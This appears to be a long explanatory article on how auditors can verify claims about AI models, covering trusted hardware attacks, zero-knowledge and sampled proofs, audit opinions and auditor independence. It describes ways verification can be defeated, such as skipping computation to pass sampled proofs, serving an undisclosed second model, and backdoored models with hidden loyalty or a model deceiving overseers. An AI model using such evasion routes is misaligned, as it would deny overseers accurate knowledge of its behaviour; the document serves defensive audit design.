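In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that this assumption matters by extracting secret keys from current Intel and AMD TEEs, using physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that these included keys for signing attestations. The attack also undermined NVIDIA's GPU protection, which depends on the processor's TEE. Other researchers had already published physical attacks on systems with older memory.

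A stolen signing key is worse for an auditor than leaked data, because whoever has the key could sign a statement about a test that never took place, and that statement would pass the usual checks.

Neither manufacturer promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. This is defensible for a product sold to cloud customers, but it means that neither company claims its TEE can withstand a determined owner.

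In December 2025, AMD did release firmware updates for a different flaw that required physical access, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that flaw as outside its threat model too. Such fixes may not last. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a talk abstract, describes how researchers used about $50 of custom hardware to defeat firmware defences that manufacturers had introduced in response to the researchers' earlier work.

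Guarding the machine wouldn't stop remote attacks. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware covered a flaw in AMD's server chips that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports without physical access. Attestation reports include the firmware's security version, so an auditor can reject versions with known flaws. If a flaw becomes public after an audit, the auditor should consider repeating the tests on updated hardware.

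### A neutral host, seals and joint custody

The auditor can insist on running the tests in a data centre that neither side owns. To prove that the tests ran there, Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's attestation with evidence from a second security chip, which the cloud provider certifies. Their prototype runs on Intel processors in Google's cloud. They assume that a provider would lose far more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by tampering. This assumption is plausible when a bank keeps its data on a rented server, but less so when the provider built the model or has invested billions in the company that did.

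*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests having a separate body certify where the hardware is and that it has not been tampered with, with sensors to detect physical access. It cites Apple as an example of a company that does this.

An auditor can also make tampering visible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses tamper-evident enclosures, cameras and random inspections as ways for rival states to check each other's data centres. If a developer had tampered with one of 100 servers and the auditor opened ten at random, the auditor would have only a 10% chance of finding it. Inspecting and sealing the few machines that will run the tests for a single audit is much easier than checking every machine that serves customers. The paper lists suitable tamper-proof enclosures among the things that engineers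 still need to develop.

Repeating the tests on chips from several manufacturers makes the results harder to fake, but it also increases the risk that someone steals the weights or the questions. Suppose each type of TEE has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If the auditor uses two types and requires the results to agree, the chance that both are compromised is 1%. But the weights and the questions are now in two places, so the chance that someone can steal them rises from 10% to 19%. In practice the chances aren't independent, since the October 2025 attack worked on both Intel and AMD chips.

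Joint custody is a stronger option for a one-off test. In the "trusted clusters" that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifying side supplies, secures and operates the computers, while the side under inspection controls the room around them and can block radio signals, limit how much data leaves, and search people on the way out. In an audit, neither the developer nor the auditor would ever have the machine to itself. The limit on the auditor matters because an auditor with physical access could use the same kind of attack to steal the weights.

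This arrangement would be slow and expensive, and it wouldn't show what happens in the developer's other data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data centre through its cables. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate facility check it. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, and a demonstration device might take a small team of engineers a few months to develop.

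For now, joint custody of a few machines seems the best way to use TEEs when the developer might cheat, because the result doesn't depend entirely on the owner being unable to extract a chip's secrets. Where joint custody isn't possible, a neutral data centre with current firmware is still much better than one run by the developer. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are orders of magnitude slower.

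## Using zero-knowledge proofs when the weights stay hidden

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check a result without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's machines. This takes four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. Both sides agree on a computation, such as running the model on 500 test questions, and software rewrites it as a very large set of equations.
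3. The developer runs the computation and produces a proof that the committed weights and the result satisfy the equations.
4. The auditor checks the proof, usually on an ordinary computer.

### Turning a model into equations

The equations use whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, which allows addition and multiplication but not ordinary division, rounding or comparison. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, build these operations from simpler ones. To prove that $b$ is $a/c$ rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer supplies a remainder $r$ and shows that

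$$2a + c = 2cb + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c.$$

If $a = 7$ and $c = 2$, only $b = 4$ and $r = 0$ fit. For functions such as exponentials, the developer shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Numbers modulo a prime wrap around, which could let a developer cheat. Modulo 31, for example, 40 and 9 are the same number, so an equation without size limits could hold even when the result is wrong. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore adds size limits to every equation. A sum of $2^{15}$ products of 8-bit numbers can reach $2^{29}$, and the system's prime is only about $2^{31}$.

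A large model produces hundreds of billions of values, too many for the auditor to check one by one. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about a single value. Suppose the developer claims that $g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + 1$ sums to 14 over the four cases where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1.

1. The developer adds up over $y$ only and sends the formula $4x + 5$. The auditor checks that its values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ add up to 14, then picks a random $x$, say 10, which gives 45.
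2. The developer sends the formula for $x = 10$, which is $3y + 21$. The auditor checks that its values at $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ add up to 45, then picks a random $y$, say 7, which gives 42.
3. The auditor checks that $g(10, 7)$ really is 42.

With 30 variables, the verifier runs 30 short rounds instead of adding about a billion terms. A developer who starts with a false total has to send a false formula, which will almost certainly disagree with the true one at the random point. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of escaping detection below $2^{-248}$ for any single sumcheck in its system.

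Sumcheck turns a claim about a layer's output into one claim about its input and another about its weights. The auditor repeats this for each layer, working backward from the model's output. Each remaining claim about the weights concerns a single value, which the developer proves against the commitment. Random masks keep the messages from revealing anything else. The auditor doesn't need to be present, because the developer can take each "random" number from a hash of everything sent so far.

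### Asking any question about hidden data and weights

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose ZkAudit, a protocol that lets an auditor request the value of any function $F$ of a model's training data and weights. First, the developer commits to every training example and takes the order of the examples from a public source of randomness. The developer then trains the model, proves each training step, and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights. The auditor names $F$, and the developer releases its value with a proof that it was computed from the committed data and weights.

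Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried several audits on image classifiers and a small film recommender. One audit estimated a film's rank among the others to check whether the recommender was suppressing it. This took 600 samples and cost $0.42 for an estimate within five percentage points, or 14,979 samples and $10.59 for one within one point. Checking that none of 1,020 training images resembled a copyright holder's picture cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, trained the recommender twice to see how a change in its inputs affected its recommendations.

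Proving a single training step on one image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. Training with whole numbers lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

For the neutrality claim, $F$ could count how many training documents praise the developer, or run the model on the auditor's news stories and compute $\theta$ with a public judge model. Either would be a much larger job than these audits, whose image classifiers had at most a few million parameters. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) propose the less ambitious approach of proving a model's benchmark results and publishing the proofs as attestations.

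The developer can refuse to compute $F$, and would have good reason to if $F$ gave away the training data. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against poisoned data. If someone poisoned the committed dataset to give the model a hidden loyalty, the proof of training would still be valid.

### Why most proofs cover an integer copy

Proving a computation takes far longer than running it, although proving times have fallen quickly. *FlashProve-Next* cites an older system that needed about an hour for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues reduced this to less than 25 seconds. Sable can now prove a run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for about 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, its proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as the runs themselves.

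These systems prove runs of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, so honest runs can give different results because of the same rounding differences that complicate replays. This leaves the equations with no single correct result to describe. An integer version gives a single correct result, but it is a slightly different model. The integer version that Solberg tested chose the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at only 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

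Solberg argues that the provider should serve the integer model to customers. Otherwise, the auditor has a proof about a model that customers don't use. Similar benchmark scores are weak evidence that the two models are equally safe, because quantization can make a model less safe while barely changing its general quality. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, so using it with closed weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs.

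In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which hides the weights. Solberg describes it as proving inference on a 4-bit integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

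By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser rule, but it still accepts a reply that someone has cut short, and in a safety audit the missing part could be the dangerous one.

### Proving a random sample of the real computation

*FlashProve-Next*, a separate project despite its name, tries to prove what the servers ran. The provider commits to the weights exactly as deployed, along with their number formats, the hidden prompts, the rule for choosing tokens, and a limit on the rounding error of each operation. A one-time proof shows that the commitment is well formed. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the commitment took 94 seconds and this proof took about an hour.

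The model then serves customers as usual while extra software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step. After each reply, the provider commits to these records and a hash selects random blocks of the computation. Blocks that take more computation are more likely to be selected. For each selected block, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded input and checks that the recorded output matches it to within the rounding limit. Errors can't build up from layer to layer because every check starts from a recorded input.

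In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honest blocks failed. But an earlier test on a model with 0.6 billion parameters found that a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used software library, caused rounding errors that exceeded the limits by up to 31 times. An honest provider therefore has to declare limits that match its real settings, or its proofs will fail.

If a share $s$ of the computation is bad, $k$ random samples include at least one bad block with probability

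$$1 - (1 - s)^k.$$

When half of the computation is bad, ten samples catch it 99.9% of the time. *FlashProve-Next* uses many more because a provider whose proof fails can change something trivial, get a new hash and try again with a new sample. The design allows for $2^{64}$ attempts over the life of the service and aims to keep the chance that any of them succeeds below $2^{-40}$. It sets aside half of that chance for other kinds of failure, so the sampling has to satisfy

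$$2^{64}(1 - s)^k \le 2^{-41}.$$

For $s = 0.5$, this gives $k = 105$. The proof takes 105 samples from each of three stages (processing the input, computing the reply and choosing the tokens), for a total of 315. An auditor can reduce this number by supplying a random seed after the provider has committed to the reply and the records. With this seed and a less demanding target, 153 samples are enough.

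### What the tolerance lets through

In this calculation, $s$ is a tolerance that the provider publishes. At the default of 0.5, the guarantee does not cover a provider that gets just under half of the computation wrong, or replaces just under half of the tokens, in every reply. *FlashProve-Next* warns that such a provider could still be within the rules. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

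The warning is too pessimistic about large changes, because a single bad block in the sample makes the proof fail. If 49% of the blocks were bad, 105 samples would almost never miss all of them. Small changes are harder to catch, and changing one word can be enough to turn a harmful answer into a harmless one. If a developer changes one token in a 500-token reply, 105 samples miss it 81% of the time. At the stricter setting, 691 samples miss it 25% of the time, and the developer can try again after a failure.

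The default makes more sense when the provider wants to save money. Replacing the committed weights with 4-bit ones made 68% of the computation fail in one test, and switching to another model made 82% fail. A developer trying to pass a safety audit can afford to run the full model and alter the reply afterwards. *FlashProve-Next* explicitly excludes such small changes. It also lets the provider redraw one of the random numbers that determine the reply, so a developer could generate several replies and send the best. The first version also doesn't cover filters that run as separate models.

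The tests also exposed a loophole for cheaters who skip work. When the cheater skipped half of the layers and recorded zeros as their inputs, it saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.011% of the computation counted as bad, because multiplying a matrix by zero correctly gives zero. The design now also counts a block as bad if any block that fed into it, up to three steps back, was faulty. An estimate for an 80-layer model suggests that a more elaborate trick could still skip about 70% of the work on the input while only about 4% counted as bad.

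The measured times come from small models:

| Model | Samples | Chip | Time to prove one reply | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 153 | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 8 MB | 10.8 s |
| 4 billion parameters | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s | 8 MB | 7.2 s |

The second run used a different chip, redesigned software and fewer samples, so we can't tell from the table how much each change helped. The run on the larger model shows that the software works at that size, but six samples offer very little protection. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model proved the computation of only one component, revealed the weights it used, and didn't link the result to the reply. The redesigned software also lacks a complete mathematical proof that it hides everything it should.

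The proof took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as the reply. *FlashProve-Next* therefore suggests proving about 1% of replies, which would still roughly double the computing needed. Proving the answers to 500 audit questions would take one chip about 79 hours for a model with less than a billion parameters.

### Proving how a model was trained

Proving that a model came from a particular training run is harder, because the proof has to cover every update to the weights. Kaizen, a system that does this for neural networks, tries to make such proofs more practical by combining the proofs of many steps more efficiently, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Liang and colleagues report that it needs 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years.

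The result would tie the committed dataset to the finished weights and rule out direct edits to them. It could also show that the developer used a seed generated by several parties, which is evidence that the defence against some undetectable backdoors lacks. Retraining randomly selected segments takes much less compute but can easily miss a single falsified segment.

Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving the finished model's score on a test instead. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor first chooses the range of passing scores and what the score measures, such as how well the model predicts the test texts or how much probability it gives to refusing a harmful request. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then calculates the score and proves it.

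With zkLLMPoT, the computation required no longer depends on the length of training. For 512 tokens, the estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate measurements of individual operations on artificial data, so a complete proof could take longer. Another limitation is that the proof applies to an integer copy of the model.

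The auditor could apply this to the neutrality claim by comparing the probability the model assigns to a sentence praising its developer with the probability it assigns to the same sentence about a competitor. This measure differs from $\theta$, which scores the model's own answers, so the auditor would need to agree on a new margin.

zkLLMPoT gains speed by leaving out all evidence of where the weights came from. A developer could prove the same score whether it trained on the declared dataset, trained on poisoned data or edited the weights by hand. A model whose loyalty appears only after a secret phrase would pass unless the auditor happened to include that phrase in the test. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

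### When a proof is worth the cost

If the developer will put its weights on a machine under joint custody, the auditor can rerun the tests there with far less computation than proving them would take, and can also inspect and fine-tune the model. Proofs are more useful when the developer refuses, or when the public needs to check the result. With a proof, anyone can verify that a particular test gave a particular result on the committed model, without trusting the auditor or a chip manufacturer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for audits on demand, sampling for large volumes of requests, and TEEs where people will trust the hardware.

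An auditor can learn something about a model's internals without seeing the weights. Because $F$ can be any function, the developer could run the auditor's probe on the hidden activations and prove that the resulting score is correct. As with other tests, the auditor should reveal the probe only after the developer has committed to the weights. With these proof systems, the developer sees both the probe and the test questions, whereas a TEE could keep them secret.

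The committed model could still be dangerous, since every proof about a backdoored model can be valid. Hiding the weights makes the backdoor harder to find, because the auditor has to ask the developer to run and prove each search. It could also conceal the Hollow-LLM attack, cited in *FlashProve-Next*, in which many of the weights do no useful work, so a supposedly large model computes little more than a small one would.

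Customers could check for themselves that they get the audited model if every reply came with a proof against the same commitment. Proofs currently take so much computation that a developer could prove only a small share of its replies, and someone outside the company should choose which ones. The company would never have to produce a proof for a model it uses only internally, so the auditor would still need computing records and interviews to find such a model.

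## Writing and renewing the audit opinion

In the written opinion, the auditor has to separate what they tested directly, what they accepted on the developer's word, and what they left open because the developer refused access. A reader who sees only "no evidence of bias" can't tell which of the three applies.

It also helps to separate the truth of a claim from the quality of the developer's evidence for it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR thought the company's staff survey showed little about the overall risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and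 would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

Wording matters most when a result is close to a threshold. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that the speed-up of its research was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor can avoid this problem by publishing the estimate, its uncertainty and the threshold together.

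### A sample opinion

Suppose an auditor has tested the neutrality claim for a fictional developer, Company X, and agreed beforehand that $\theta$, the model's partiality towards its own company, must be below 0.03. A short opinion might read:

> In March, the chat model that Company X served to ordinary users met the agreed standard of neutrality. On 200 news stories that the auditor chose, $\theta$ was 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.001 to 0.023. The auditor collected these answers through unannounced customer accounts. The auditor also drew 299 answers about Company X and its competitors from the company's log and replayed them on a trusted copy of the model, and all of them matched. If another model had written at least 1% of such answers in the log, this check had at least a 95% chance of finding one, assuming that replay exposes every switch. All the auditor's own questions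 appeared in the log, but the auditor relied on Company X's word that the log and the training records were complete. Company X refused access to models that it uses only internally, and it did not let the auditor speak to staff without a manager present. This opinion therefore does not cover internal models, and the auditor gives no weight to the fact that no employee reported a problem. The auditor searched for inputs that make the model covertly favour Company X and found none. Because the available methods miss some backdoors, the auditor gives no opinion on whether such an input exists. This opinion applies only to the weights and configuration behind the attached hash. It expires on June 30, or earlier if Company X changes either.

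Only one of the neutrality claim's two parts passes. Accountants call a refusal to judge a "disclaimer of opinion". That wording suits the part about hidden inputs better than "no backdoor found", which many readers would take as a pass. Readers can also see from the 1% figure how much cheating the replays could have missed.

### Several checks, one lie

Combining all the checks into one detection rate can mislead, because the simple calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose a model has a hidden loyalty and the auditor applies three checks. A backdoor scan finds such loyalties 50% of the time, an inspection of the model's internals 60%, and a search of the training data 70%. If the checks fail independently, all three miss the loyalty with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, so the auditor has a 94% chance of finding it.

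But all three checks examine the model that the developer disclosed. If the developer put the loyalty in a second, undisclosed model that serves some customers, the scan, the inspection and the data search will all come back clean. Let $c$ be the chance that a cheating developer has done this, and $p_i$ the chance that check $i$ works when it hasn't. The chance of missing the loyalty is then

$$c + (1 - c)\prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

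With $c = 0.2$, this comes to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.06 = 0.248$, about four times the original figure. Even a perfect fourth check of the disclosed model could only reduce it to 0.2. A mediocre check that doesn't depend on the disclosure can reduce it more. If questions from ordinary accounts expose the loyalty half the time wherever it is, independently of the other checks, the chance of missing it falls from 0.248 to 0.124.

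The difference affects what a reader should believe after a clean audit. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden loyalty, and none of the checks raises false alarms. If the reader multiplies the three failure rates, a clean audit lowers that chance to 0.7%. If the reader allows for the undisclosed model, the chance falls only to 2.7%, or to 1.4% when the audit includes the questions from ordinary accounts.

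| One lie | Checks it can defeat together | What could still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A second model serves some customers | Inspection of weights, backdoor scans, checks of training records | Questions from ordinary accounts; computing records |
| The log omits some traffic | Replays, checks of the router, monitoring of sampled answers | Searching the log for the auditor's own questions |
| Someone signs attestations with a stolen key | Every result that relies on that key | Repeating the tests on a machine under joint custody |
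| The developer recognises the auditor's accounts | Unannounced tests, fingerprints | Replaying answers that real customers received |

Nobody has a good way to measure $c$, and the three detection rates may not be independent even when the developer discloses the right model. If the auditor accepts $c = 0.2$ but doesn't know how the three checks overlap, the combined chance of detection could be anywhere from 56% to 80%. The lower figure is the best single check's rate after allowing for the lie. It seems better to report each check's rate separately, with the assumptions it shares with the others, than to publish a single combined figure that looks precise.

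### Who controls publication

The developer may be able to remove parts of the auditor's opinion after it is written. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication.

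The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff might take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Observers might prevent leaks, but they would make private interviews impossible. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

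Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI says it generally removes confidential details but doesn't seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose large cuts.

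Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the information and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

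Brinsa reports that METR had sole control of the methods and conclusions in its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details.

Readers can still check part of the reasoning. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other reasonable assumptions, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team settled on "about twice", partly because of evidence that outsiders can't see. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

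METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures protect readers by showing roughly where the gaps are, but readers still can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the missing evidence, and METR's own team was not unanimous.

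Transluce has editorial control over the report on its OpenAI pilot, with two restrictions. OpenAI gets the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

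The ban on results about internal models could matter more than the redactions. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its overseers, the committee would learn of it but the public might not. The committee is better placed than the public to demand a correction, but customers and regulators could not tell whether it had demanded one.

Apollo Research negotiated a useful limit on redactions. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the missing attestation limits its conclusions. An attestation makes the company answerable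 for what its staff said, but management is unlikely to provide one for a statement that contradicts its own account.

Auditors have their own reasons to withhold material. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises a post in which its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods. The Canadian institute would withhold sensitive details, such as data on biological weapons or ways to bypass safeguards, because publishing them could help attackers or contaminate future tests.

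An auditor can make redactions less damaging by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the full report alongside the redacted version, so that nobody can change the full text unnoticed before its release. A second auditor could also read the full version and publish a judgment of whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Trade secrets lose value quickly in this industry, so the contract could end each redaction on a set date unless the company justifies keeping it.

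### Disclosing the assessor's working conditions

Two audits can reach the same conclusion under very different conditions. Transluce will document the conditions it worked under in its final report on the OpenAI pilot, using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. If every assessor reports against the same standard, readers can compare assessors' independence and access without obtaining the contracts, which are rarely public.

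METR's assessment of Anthropic shows why such details matter. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff to learn what those models could do.

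Good disclosure can also reveal weaknesses that the auditor accepted. For its risk report on four companies in early 2026, METR let any participant withdraw without public notice until that participant had approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

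METR stands by that report, and none of the companies had a right to approve it. But readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left when the findings looked bad. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on a company's good faith should insist that the company can't withdraw in secret.

### Overseeing the auditors

Disclosure doesn't help much if the auditor is incompetent or too close to the developer. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it from inside the company, though Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they audit, and they want a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for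 a lenient auditor.

They propose two institutions to enforce such rules. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at several levels and for particular specialities. A separate nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but the government would have the final say on its standards. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) already covers similar topics, including licensing, independence and collusion.

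Demand for auditors will soon grow. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that from January 2028 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A compliance audit might check only whether a company followed its own policy, so a company with a weak policy could pass.

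Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans for auditing are advancing faster than the science. Companies make no standardised, cleanly verifiable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. She argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. On this view, accreditation could give official approval to methods that don't work.

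That is a strong objection to certifying a model as "safe", but a weaker one to certifying narrow claims such as neutrality, where the auditor can state a margin and an error rate. Accreditation could start with checks whose error rates researchers can measure, such as replays and canary queries. The oversight body could also test auditors directly by giving them a mix of clean models and models with planted behaviours, then counting misses and false accusations.

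### When an opinion expires

A competent audit can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state explicitly the conditions on which their findings depend, and want the findings to lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds. They recommend periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture, additional reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of anything that changes quickly.

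The developer should have to announce relevant changes, but the auditor also needs ways to notice them without being told:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | How the auditor could notice from ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including a lower-precision copy | Customers no longer get the inspected model | Collect one-word fingerprints at intervals |
| New hidden instructions | The same weights may treat the developer differently | Ask about a fixed, private set of news stories and compare $\theta$ |
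| New serving software or routing | Some customers may get different settings or another model | Send the same questions from several countries and platforms |
| New filters or other safeguards | The product may answer requests that it used to block, or block new ones | Repeat a private set of borderline requests |

Frequent monitoring produces false alarms. If a weekly test wrongly signals a change 1% of the time, an honest developer has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a second test and a request for an explanation before the auditor withdraws the opinion. Requiring two alarms in a row on separate samples would cut the chance of a false withdrawal to about 0.5% a year, if the errors are independent. Repeating a test doesn't help if it doesn't cover what changed. For example, if the developer changes only the model's answers about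 biology, a weekly test about news stories will miss the change.

Companies update their products so often that a full audit after every change would be impractical. After a small change, the auditor could rerun a sample of the tests and renew the opinion if the results still hold. New weights or weaker safeguards should suspend the opinion until the auditor has done more work. ForHumanity has separate provisions for a certificate's period of validity, warnings that it is at risk, and its withdrawal. These would let readers distinguish an unexplained alarm from a failed audit.

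A developer may want the opinion to cover future models too. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a report in which Anthropic extended its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to later models within a specified scope. Extending conclusions this way avoids repeating the work for near-identical models, but if the developer alone decides whether a new model falls within the scope, it can effectively renew its own audit.

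Tests run from customer accounts can't detect a change in a model that only the company's staff use. The auditor should at least ask when each internal model became available to most employees, a date METR used in its assessment of Anthropic. An opinion on internal models also needs to expire after a short, fixed period, because a new model could be in use for months before anyone outside the company hears of it.
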